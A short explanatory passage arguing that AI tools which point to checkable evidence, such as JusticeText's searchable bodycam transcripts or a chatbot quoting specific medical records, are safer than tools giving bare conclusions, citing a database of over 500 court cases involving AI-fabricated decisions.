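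Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone submitted material that AI had made up, usually court decisions that do not exist. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025, and in many of them the person who submitted the material had no lawyer. A judge can fine a lawyer who should have checked, but someone who used a chatbot because she could not afford a lawyer had no obvious way to check and may lose a good claim as a result.

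Tools that point to evidence are safer than tools that only supply conclusions. JusticeText, a program for public defenders, transcribes police body camera and interview recordings and makes them searchable. A lawyer whose client supposedly reached for his waistband can search hours of footage for the words "stop reaching" and watch that moment. The transcript may be wrong, but she can listen to the officer herself. If the program's only output were that the police report was accurate, she would have to watch the whole recording to check.

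A patient might ask a chatbot to compare a doctor's note with her earlier records. If the chatbot quotes the line about a blood thinner and the date of her last prescription, she can look both up. If it only says that the note "appears consistent", she could be worse off than before, because she may stop reading the note herself.
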